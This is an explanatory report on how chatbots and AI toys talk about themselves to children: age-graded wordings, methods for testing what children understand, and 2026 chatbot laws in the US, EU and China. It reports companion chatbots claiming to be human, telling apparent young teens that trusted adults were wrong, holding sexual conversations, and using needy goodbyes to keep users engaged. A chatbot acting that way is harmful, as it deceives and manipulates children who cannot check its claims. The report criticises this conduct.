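To make a chatbot sound less like a person, the choice of verb probably matters more than whether it says "I". A child can check "I can count to ten", but not "I care". Kim and colleagues replaced "I" with "AI" in their experiment's impersonal transcript, but kept the claim that the AI "knows being ignored can be upsetting", which still implies that a machine can understand. A three-year-old might also wonder who "the AI" is. For young children, it seems simpler to keep "I" and use verbs for things they can observe, such as "tell", "count" and "play".

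Refusals need more careful wording. "I can't" sounds like inability, so a child who later hears the toy discuss the same subject may decide that it lied. "I won't" sounds like the toy's own decision. "I'm not allowed to" is more accurate when a company has set a rule, and even four-year-olds know about rules, but it suggests that the toy would like to answer and somebody is stopping it. "That's a question for a grown-up" avoids these implications and lets the child know whom to ask.

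Şahin recommends that a chatbot explain why it can't answer, so that the child can ask differently next time. This suits children old enough to follow the reason. The explanation may also help a child who wants to get around the rule, so it should describe the danger without revealing which words triggered the refusal.

Naming the makers tells a child whose purpose the chatbot serves, but a young child may imagine a person speaking through the device. Children know about makers before they wonder about the makers' motives, so "People made me to help with reading" seems reasonable from about six, and the chatbot can leave out the company's commercial interest until about nine. Both ages are guesses that testing could correct.

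A chatbot playing a pirate can say that it wants treasure and misses its parrot, and constant reminders that it is a program would spoil the story. Children of three or four already move in and out of their own pretend games, so a chatbot could mark the start and end of a story with fixed phrases, such as "Now I'm a pirate" and "The story's over. I'm the talking toy again." It should also drop the role whenever its words matter outside the story, for instance when a child is frightened, wants to stop, asks for real help or asks whether it is real. The interruption will annoy some children, but it is better than having the character plead with a child who wants to stop and go to bed.

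### When the simple answer is disputed

A six-year-old can follow the short statement "I have no goals." But language models pursue goals in tests, if imperfectly, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as wanting. "Nobody knows whether I want things" is more careful about inner states, but a six-year-old may think it is a poor answer or remember only that the chatbot might want things.

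When simplifying a chatbot's statement, it helps to ask what a child will do after hearing it. A child who hears "I don't get sad when you go" can leave without guilt. This is the right outcome even if there is a small chance that chatbots have feelings, because a five-year-old shouldn't stay up late to comfort one. A child who hears "I have no goals" may conclude that nothing in the conversation is meant to influence them. If the company trained the chatbot to keep children talking, that conclusion is wrong and makes the child easier to influence. A flat denial of goals is therefore riskier than a flat denial of sadness.

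The sentence about goals is better split into "My job is to help you read" and "The company that made me wants you to keep using me." Neither requires a child to decide whether a machine can want anything. However, the word "job" may make a child picture someone who gets paid and goes home.

"I don't get sad the way you do" is true on nearly every view of chatbot feelings, including the view that chatbots have none. But a child may infer that the chatbot gets sad in some *other* way, so a writer should test it against the plainer "I don't get sad". Most experts in the surveys described earlier doubted that the systems of 2020 and 2024 were conscious, so the plain denial is a defensible simplification for a young child, although a company should reconsider it if expert opinion shifts. Children from about ten accept "I don't know" as a good answer to an impossible question, so the chatbot can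 express the uncertainty from that age on.

A child who believes the chatbot's denial is still relying on the company that trained it, and no wording removes this difficulty. The chatbot can explain this to teenagers, who can understand it.

### Four sentences for four ages

The wordings below are proposals that nobody has tested with children yet. Each is usable only if it is true of the product. For example, a toy whose maker charges no subscription needs a different line about money.

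The first original statement is "I want to help you." Children should not take it to mean that the chatbot has a kind wish and will therefore always give good help.

| Age | Proposed wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | "I can tell you animal names. Sometimes I get them wrong." | Children this young probably hear "I want to" as "I will". An adult can check this claim with them. |
| 6–8 | "People made me to help with reading. I make mistakes, so ask a grown-up too." | Children know about makers, but many think a machine could go against its programming. |
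| 9–12 | "My job is to help with homework. The company that made me also wants you to keep using me." | Children this age can probably follow a commercial motive but seldom think of it unprompted. |
| 13–17 | "People built me to work on what you ask. That doesn't mean I feel a wish to help. The company also makes money when people use me." | Teenagers can separate what a system does from what it feels. |

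The next is "I promise I'll always be here." For young children, taking out the word "promise" isn't enough.

| Age | Proposed wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | "Time to stop now. A grown-up can tell you when we can play again." | It predicts nothing, and it leaves the decision with someone who can make it. |
| 6–8 | "Some days I might not work. My battery could be flat. It won't be because of you." | At about seven, children excuse a speaker who couldn't keep a commitment, so they need to hear a cause. |
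| 9–12 | "I can't promise that. The company that runs me could change me or switch me off." | It names who decides. Children this age may otherwise conclude that a broken promise was never a promise. |
| 13–17 | "I can't promise that. The company could close this service, and I might not remember our chats. It's worth having people to talk to as well." | A teenager may know all this and still have come to depend on the chatbot. |

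A child asks a chatbot what happens if you mix two cleaning products, and the chatbot refuses by saying, "I can't help with that, it could hurt someone." A young child may not know what "it" means, or may feel accused.

| Age | Proposed wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | "Those bottles can hurt you. Don't touch them. Get a grown-up now." | It says what is dangerous and what to do. An explanation can come from the adult. |
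| 6–8 | "Mixing those can make a gas that hurts people. You're not in trouble for asking. Please tell a grown-up." | Children this age may judge themselves harshly for harm they never meant. |
| 9–12 | "Some cleaning products make poisonous gas together, so I have a rule not to explain mixing them. If someone already has, get out and tell an adult." | It gives the reason for the rule and covers the child who asked because of an accident. |
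| 13–17 | "I won't explain how to mix them, because the gas can injure people. I'm not assuming you meant harm. I can tell you how to store them safely." | It separates the danger from the teenager's motives and offers some help. |

A chatbot that says "I'll be sad if you go" is claiming to have a feeling. A plain goodbye may be the best replacement at any age. The versions for different ages are for a child who asks whether the chatbot will be sad.

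| Age | Proposed wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | "No, I'm a talking toy. I don't get sad. Bye-bye!" | "I'm a toy" alone isn't enough, because many preschoolers think a machine can feel. |
| 6–8 | "I'm a computer program, so I don't get sad the way you do. You can stop whenever you like." | It adds a reason, and permission to leave. The phrase "the way you do" needs the closest testing. |
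| 9–12 | "I can say 'I'm sad', but that doesn't show I feel it. Most experts think chatbots don't. It's fine to go." | Children this age can begin to separate a sentence from evidence for it. |
| 13–17 | "Most experts doubt it, but nobody has a test that settles it. My makers trained how I talk about feelings, so don't go by my word. You don't need to stay for me." | It admits the dispute without using it as a reason to stay. |

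The preschool versions use two or three very short sentences because the child has to remember them while listening. The teenage versions are probably too long for a voice assistant, so a designer could have the assistant say the first sentence and save the rest for a follow-up question. Şahin also recommends adapting chatbots to language ability and memory as well as age. A nine-year-old who is new to the language may do better with the wording for six-year-olds.

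### Parents, teachers and lessons about robots

An adult can explain to a child what a chatbot's short statement leaves out. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary*, the researcher Ying Xu recommends telling children openly that they are talking to a program, and designing AI to involve parents. Her team built Rosita, a bilingual character in an electronic storybook for children aged three to six. Rosita asked the child about the story and also asked parent and child "family questions" together, which families answered with their own memories and experiences.

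The same method might work for statements about minds. When a five-year-old asks whether a toy is sad, the toy could say, "No. What makes *you* sad? You could tell your dad." This is an extrapolation, because Xu's team studied language and family conversation, not children's beliefs about the character, and the brain-imaging study with Fluffo doesn't provide the missing evidence. There is still some reason to expect children to be receptive, because Tolksdorf and colleagues observed in 2021 that children often looked to their caregivers for guidance when dealing with a social robot.

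Older children often use chatbots without a parent nearby, and sometimes without a parent's knowledge. The University of Oulu's *Does your child have a friend who is an AI?* reports preliminary findings from a 2025 Finnish workshop with children aged 10 to 12, many of whom described AI as a friend. In a survey before the workshop, only one parent thought their child had any experience with AI. Statements written for this age group therefore have to make sense without an adult's help.

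Schools could teach children how these machines work, but lessons can also mislead them. In *A child-robot theater afterschool program*, Dong, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a nine-week programme they ran in an American elementary school with many low-income pupils. Children aged six to ten drew, danced, made music and acted with robots, and some programmed the robots' speech and movements. The robot Nao gave half of each week's lecture. The programme led up to a play in which robots go trick-or-treating and feel afraid, angry and joyful.

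Before and after the programme, children said whether a robot, a baby and a beetle could do 20 things, such as feel guilty, get hungry or make choices. "No" scored 0, "kinda" scored 0.5 and "yes" scored 1.

| What children rated in robots | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Feelings | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Bodily sensations | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that children gained a more realistic understanding of robots' agency and senses, but the evidence is thin. The fall in the agency children attributed to robots did not differ reliably from the changes for babies and beetles, and the study had no comparison group of children who missed the programme. Only 16 children answered beforehand and 11 afterwards, and the researchers replaced missing data with average scores.

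The rise in ratings of feelings was not reliable either, but it fits what nine of the children said in open interviews. Before the programme, they talked about robots that would "do whatever I say". Afterwards they talked more about robots being happy, proud or embarrassed. Some may have been describing the characters in the play, since they had spent nine weeks rehearsing robots with emotions. A teacher who uses drama could end by having each child type "I'm scared" into the robot's program, hear the robot say it, and then change the line to "I'm a sandwich". The child would see that a robot can say something untrue about itself because a person typed the words. Children would need a further explanation for a chatbot built on a language model, since nobody types each of its lines.

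### Testing what children understood

The best test is a conversation with the product the child will use. To find out whether "My job is to help you read" stops six-year-olds from thinking that a chatbot wants to help, a writer could randomly assign half the children to hear that sentence and half to hear "I want to help you read". Everything else should be the same, including the small talk. In a 2022 experiment with children aged seven to ten, a robot that asked questions such as "How are you?" gained more trust than one that didn't.

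An interview could then run as follows:

1. Ask an open question first: "What did it mean when it said that?" A yes-or-no question would put the word "want" into the child's head.
2. Ask, "Does it want to help you?" Mix this with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as "Does it eat breakfast?"
3. Ask the same questions about a teacher and a lamp.
4. After every answer, right or wrong, ask "Why?" in the same tone.
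5. Give the child something to do that depends on the belief.
6. Repeat the main questions a week or two later.

The comparisons are needed to interpret a score. In Dong and colleagues' study, robots' average of 0.76 for feelings over the two interviews looks less high beside 0.65 for beetles and 0.91 for babies. A lifeless object such as a lamp is also a useful comparison, because a child who says that the lamp wants to help too is probably playing or agreeing with everything. The study included no such object, so it can't show how many children would have said yes about one.

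Asking children "Why?" helps distinguish those who give the same answer for different reasons. A child who says "It wants to help because it's nice" has the misunderstanding the writer was trying to remove, while one who says "It wants to because that's what it's for" may only be describing the chatbot's function loosely. Two people who don't know which version each child heard should sort these explanations independently.

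The task in step 5 depends on the sentence being tested. If the chatbot claims to help, it could give a doubtful answer, and the researcher could note whether the child checks it with an adult. If the chatbot says goodbye, the researcher could time how long the child stays, as De Freitas and colleagues did with adults. Afterwards, the researcher should tell children who heard a sad goodbye that the toy is fine and that they did nothing wrong.

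The delayed retest matters because a child can repeat a new sentence for ten minutes without having changed their mind. Parents can also note what the child says at home. In a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, children aged five to ten learned from a chatbot that "Bungo" would make it speak faster. At least half then tried the word on a parent who was speaking slowly, and 55% of parents said that their child kept using it at home. Some of the children were surely joking, but the result shows that children can start using a chatbot's words with people.

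### What can spoil the test

Young children tend to say yes, and the breakfast question helps detect this. The researcher can also offer a choice, "Does it help because it wants to, or because people made it that way?", and swap the order of the options for half the children. Some will sensibly answer "both", and the researcher should record that instead of pressing them to choose.

Children also try to please the person asking. The adult who introduced the chatbot shouldn't conduct the interview, and the interviewer can say, "I didn't make this, and I don't mind what you think of it." Helping a child with a difficult question can give away the expected answer. Dong and colleagues' interviewers rephrased questions and gave examples when children struggled, which makes it harder to know whether the answers were the children's own. On the retest, a child may think the first answer was wrong,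 so the interviewer should explain that everyone gets the questions twice.

A hidden operator ensures that every child hears the same words, which is useful in an early trial. But a person chooses better replies than many products do, so the final test should use the product itself and log what it says. Results from videos and written transcripts may also differ from results with the product, because a child may react more strongly to a chatbot that addresses them by name.

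Narrow samples can make a wording look better or worse than it is. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, boys rated the warm chatbot higher than girls did on all five qualities, but boys' and girls' ratings of the transparent one were similar. A group with too many boys would probably exaggerate the appeal of warm wording. Speech recognition works less well for bilingual children than for children who speak only English, so some children in a live test may be reacting to a chatbot that keeps mishearing them. Expectations also vary by country. In a 2014 study, Pakistani children expected more of a robot's social abilities than Dutch children did, and were more disappointed when it failed to understand them.

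### How many children to test

Eight or ten children are enough to discover that a sentence confuses people, because one child's explanation can reveal a misreading the design team hadn't thought of. Measuring whether a new version works better takes many more children.

Suppose 60% of six-year-olds who hear the old sentence say that the chatbot wants to help, and the writer hopes to bring this down to 40%. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the wording makes no difference, such a study has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one, and if the true fall is 20 points, it has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of children in each group is

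n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.5 is the average of the two percentages. The study therefore needs about 194 children, or 97 per group. If one in ten might miss the retest, the researcher should recruit 108 per group.

With 20 children per group, the same study would detect the fall about one time in four, so failing to detect it would be weak evidence against the wording. Detecting a smaller fall, from 60% to 50%, would take about 388 children per group.

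These figures are for one sentence at one age, so testing it separately in all four age groups would take 776 children. Detecting a 20-point difference between two ages in the new wording's effect would take about twice as many children in each group. A company that can run only one full test should choose the age at which it expects a misreading to do the most harm, which is probably about seven for "I promise I'll always be here."

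## Checking the statements against laws and company rules

After testing a sentence with six-year-olds, a company still has to check that it is allowed to use the sentence. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and those in the two strictest states change during 2027. Older rules mostly require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, while the newest forbid particular claims, including some that toys and companion chatbots already make.

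### California

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. A company that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the user is talking to AI (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must also remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". The law does not otherwise stop a companion chatbot from telling a child "I love you".

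Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter successor, SB 1119, in September 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after a Californian teenager, Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that even OpenAI supported it. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion chatbot from doing 14 things with anyone under 18. Several of them concern what it tells the child about itself:

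- claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human"
- claiming to understand the child because of "a special or unique relationship"
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently

The law also requires periodic notices that the child is talking to AI, in language and a format suitable for a child. Other disclosures must be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". That standard is close to requiring the kind of comprehension test described in the previous section, but "child" means anyone under 18, so a company might argue that a notice fifteen-year-olds understand is enough. By 2028 companies must also test their interfaces with children and parents. Those tests cover whether people can find and use the safety features, not what they think the chatbot is.

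These duties begin on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, but the deletion has no delayed date. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so on a literal reading the state will have no disclosure rule specific to minors for the first half of 2027, which lawmakers may not have intended. Companies would still have to notify users when a "reasonable person" would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Few reasonable people would think that about a teddy bear, so during those months a company might not have to notify a four-year-old using such a toy.

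### New York

New York already requires reminders every three hours. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media calling the law "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country".

The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers generative AI that converses "via writing or sound" and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. That includes general assistants and talking toys as well as companion apps, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. Companies may offer 12 "unsafe" features only to users they have checked are adults. The barred features include outputs that:

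- suggest the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions"
- state or imply a personal relationship, a professional relationship or a position of authority
- present personal opinions or emotional appeals as the chatbot's own
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions

Read literally, this would rule out some wordings suggested in the previous section. A pirate who misses his parrot is a fictional character who experiences human emotions, even if the toy clearly marks where the story starts and ends. A toy that answers "Are you sad?" with "No. What makes *you* sad?" has gone beyond a direct response. "My favourite colour is blue" is arguably a personal opinion. The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify such cases, and a court might read the law more narrowly. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum,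 a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

The version of the bill that the New York State Senate first considered was even stricter and would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me". Dropping that rule was reasonable, since nobody has shown that changing the pronoun changes what children believe.

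The law also bars deceiving minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". This makes it risky for a chatbot to tell a teenager that most experts doubt chatbots have feelings but nobody has a test that settles the question, even though that is accurate. A cautious company would probably have its chatbot simply deny having feelings. California's wording is easier to comply with, because saying that the question is unsettled isn't a claim to be sentient.

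### What the two strictest laws leave out

The entries below use the eight earlier headings for self-descriptions to show how much of what a chatbot says about itself these laws cover. They are interpretations of the texts, and no court has tested them.

| Heading | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Bars claims to be human, sentient or conscious | Bars suggestions that it is human or alive |
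| Goals and wants | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless it is an emotional appeal |
| Feelings and care | Bars claims to be capable of emotion | Bars suggestions of human emotions or a personal relationship |
| Choices and refusals | Not mentioned | "I don't like talking about that" may count as an opinion |
| Promises | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Its own mistakes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
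| Harm it might do or suffer | "You hurt my feelings" is a claim of emotion | The same, and probably an emotional appeal |
| Lines in character | No exception for fiction | Expressly includes fictional characters |

Both laws focus on feelings and personhood. Neither has a rule aimed at "I promise I'll always be here", which seven-year-olds are especially likely to misunderstand, or at "I would never hurt you". General consumer-protection law may cover some of these statements, since it applies to many kinds of deceptive statements. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

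### Other states and Congress

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Their shared requirements are mostly disclosure, crisis protocols and safeguards for minors, but the details differ. Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, while Oregon will bar companies from letting chatbots simulate romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. A company that sells one toy nationwide will probably write the toy's lines to meet the strictest state's law.

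Congress had passed no comparable law by late October 2026. The House approved a package of online safety measures for children in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes the package's future as unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, some about chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed another framework, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June.

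The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go furthest. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification, and make every chatbot disclose that it is not human, both at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes.

### Other countries

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Act's preamble adds that companies should take age into account when a system is meant for children. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities "due to their age" to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that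 encourages children to take on increasingly risky challenges. A chatbot's sad goodbye would rarely meet that threshold by itself.

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* describes specific duties on emotional dependency, addiction and the protection of minors. These services may not generate content for minors that could "trigger extreme emotional responses" (China Daily, *New rules on AI set to protect minors*, 2026). Whether a sentence breaks this rule depends on how it could affect the child, not on whether it is true. "I can't live without you" would be more likely to break it than "I'm happy today", although both claim a feeling.

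Australia's codes for age-restricted material have covered companion chatbots since March 2026. They require age checks before a chatbot can produce material such as sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, but they don't regulate its claims to be a friend. In Britain, the Online Safety Act covers chatbots on services where users share content or search the web, but some one-to-one chatbots fall outside it. The government announced in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. That change would not affect a chatbot telling a child "I get lonely", because the statement isn't illegal content.

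### Company rules

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under these principles, models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage support from people offline and set clear expectations about what the chatbot is. The principles give no guidance on how to speak to younger children, such as a five-year-old whose teddy bear runs on an OpenAI model.

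Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude from denying that it is an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know, even when it is playing a character. It treats role-play set up by the user as performance, not lying, a distinction that a young child may not make. The constitution also allows Claude to express something like emotions in suitable contexts, to the extent that it has them, because Anthropic doesn't want Claude to hide its internal states. A company that builds a children's product on Claude would need stricter instructions to comply with the new California and New York laws. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be 18 or over, but other companies can offer Claude to minors with added safeguards.

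In 2025, Google began letting parents give children under 13 access to its Gemini chatbot, and advised parents to explain that Gemini isn't human. This leaves the disclosure partly to parents, whom a young child may find more credible than the chatbot, but it depends on parents giving the explanation.

Two companies have restricted access by age. Character AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. If its age checks work, the bots that ParentsTogether Action tested using fictional users aged 12 to 15 should no longer be available to children of that age. In January 2026 Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version, but it kept its general assistant open to them.

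Toy makers can cause the problem with their own scripts, as FoloToy did with the opening line of its bear, Kumma. The company stopped selling the bear in November 2025 after testers published its sexual conversations, but resumed sales within weeks. Any company can change its rules as quickly, which is a reason not to treat company rules as a substitute for law.

### Four approaches

SB 243, Article 50 and the reminder laws call for telling users that a chatbot is a machine. This disclosure is true, costs companies little and takes nothing away from anyone, and companies can show it to all users without checking their ages. But most children already know they are talking to a machine, and many think machines can feel, so the disclosure does little to counter a statement like "I'll be lonely without you". Some researchers also think repeated reminders could upset lonely users.

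**Forbidding claims of feeling or personhood** seems fair, because a child can't check whether a toy gets lonely. It also spares the child from choosing between a banner and a character that contradict each other. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected to an earlier version of New York's bill, arguing that broad bans on emotional expression and personalisation would eliminate adaptive tutoring, creative writing and special-education tools that use emotion to motivate learners (CCIA, 2026). "Eliminate" is too strong, since a tutor can choose harder questions without saying it is proud. The objection about creative writing is stronger, because New York's final law includes fictional characters. California's narrower list avoids some of these problems.

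SB 1119 requires lasting memory and push notifications to be off by default for children. It also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. New York bars chatbots from using personal information that a minor shared in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. Children can become attached to a chatbot without believing anything false about it, so these limits on companion features could protect even a teenager who knows that the character feels nothing.

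The memory that keeps a child attached to a chatbot can also help it tutor a child who struggles with fractions. The Business Council of New York State argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that withdrawing or restricting educational tools would hurt lower-income students most, because they may use them in place of a private tutor. California's defaults handle this better than New York's ban because a parent can turn the memory back on. However, the defaults stay in place for a child whose parents never link an account.

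The best argument for barring minors from companion chatbots is that it doesn't rely on a child noticing or understanding anything. These chatbots have claimed to be human and said that trusted adults were wrong when talking to testers who posed as young teenagers, and no long trial has shown that such products are safe for children. A company that can't keep its characters from saying these things has a weak case for offering them to minors.

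The main argument against a ban is that it takes away help along with harm. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, because he thought it would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for minors, according to a California Legislature analysis. Many young British users feel supported by a chatbot, and some turn to one because they have nobody else to talk to. Closing the service doesn't give those children a person to confide in. CCIA also warns that minors could move to foreign or underground services with no safeguards.

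Age checks also burden adults, because a company has to check everyone to find the children. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information afterwards. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts age verification and blanket bans among the ineffective ideas lawmakers carried over from social media, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards.

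A ban that covers only companion chatbots may also miss much of what worries people. In the Australian survey, far more children had used assistants than companions, often for something personal or social. A teenager who loses access to a companion character can have the same conversation with ChatGPT.

The case for a ban is strongest for companion characters used by young children, who are the most likely to believe that the character has feelings. There is also little evidence that they would lose any benefits. The case is much weaker for seventeen-year-olds, and weaker still if the ban covers general assistants. CCIA wants New York's protections to stop at 13, in line with "established practices". But American teenagers' ratings of what AI can think and feel were flat from 13 to 19, so those practices don't reflect a sudden change in how children understand machines. SB 1119's gradual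 approach seems more sensible. It lets parents cut off access for children under 16 and relaxes some memory limits from that age.

All four approaches rely on findings that cover only some of the ages they regulate.

| Approach | Finding it relies on | Who was studied | What is missing for ages 0–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say it is a machine | Hearing that a robot lacks feelings can reduce trust and closeness | Children aged 8 to 10 | Children under 7, and teenagers in real conversations. Most legal notices mention only AI, not feelings. |
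| Forbid claims | Children attribute feelings to machines, and many would comfort a robot that said it was sad | Children aged 3 to 6 and 9 to 15 | A test of the same chatbot with and without the claim |
| Limit features | Safeguards can weaken in long chats, and needy goodbyes keep people talking | Products tested by adults, and adult users | Any test of a one-hour limit or of memory with minors |
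| Bar minors | Companions gave harmful replies to apparent young teenagers | Adults posing as children aged 12 to 15 | A comparison of children with and without access |

The second approach has support across the widest range of ages, but nobody will know how much a ban on such claims would change what children believe until someone runs the missing test. Some preschoolers would presumably still believe that a chatbot has feelings after it stopped saying so.

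### Checking a toy's goodbye

Suppose a toy bear built on a language model, sold for ages three and up, tells a child at bedtime, "I'm your best friend and I'll miss you."

The first step is to check whether each rule covers the bear. In the California State Assembly's summary, the state's definition of a companion chatbot includes "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A toy that remembers the child from day to day easily fits this description. The maker of a toy that forgets, as Miko 3 largely did, could argue that its toy doesn't. New York's law has no such test, so it covers the bear as long as the bear gives ongoing, adaptive answers. The table assumes that all three rules apply.

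| Rule | "I'm your best friend" | "I'll miss you" |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force in December 2026) | Allowed, if the toy discloses that it is AI and gives the reminders | Allowed on the same condition |
| California, SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Probably allowed: it claims a relationship, but not a special understanding of the child | Probably barred, because missing someone is an emotion. It may also discourage a break. |
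| New York (from January 2027) | Barred: it states a personal relationship | Barred: it suggests human emotions, and is probably an emotional appeal |

The result under SB 1119 is the least certain. A lawyer for the company might argue that "I'll miss you" is only a polite phrase and that the bear never claimed to be "capable of emotion". That argument is weak for a toy aimed at three-year-olds, who have little reason to suspect that a speaker doesn't feel what it expresses. It would be harder to make under New York's law, which covers what a chatbot suggests or implies. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) lists pretending to be a friend among the features that companies must block.

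"Bye-bye! I'm a talking toy. A grown-up can tell you when it's time to play again" should pass all three, provided the toy also gives the required notices. A maker who checked only for banned words might instead choose "I'll be right here waiting for you." That line has a fair chance of being legal in California because it doesn't name an emotion or claim friendship. But a four-year-old could still take it as a promise and think they shouldn't keep the bear waiting.
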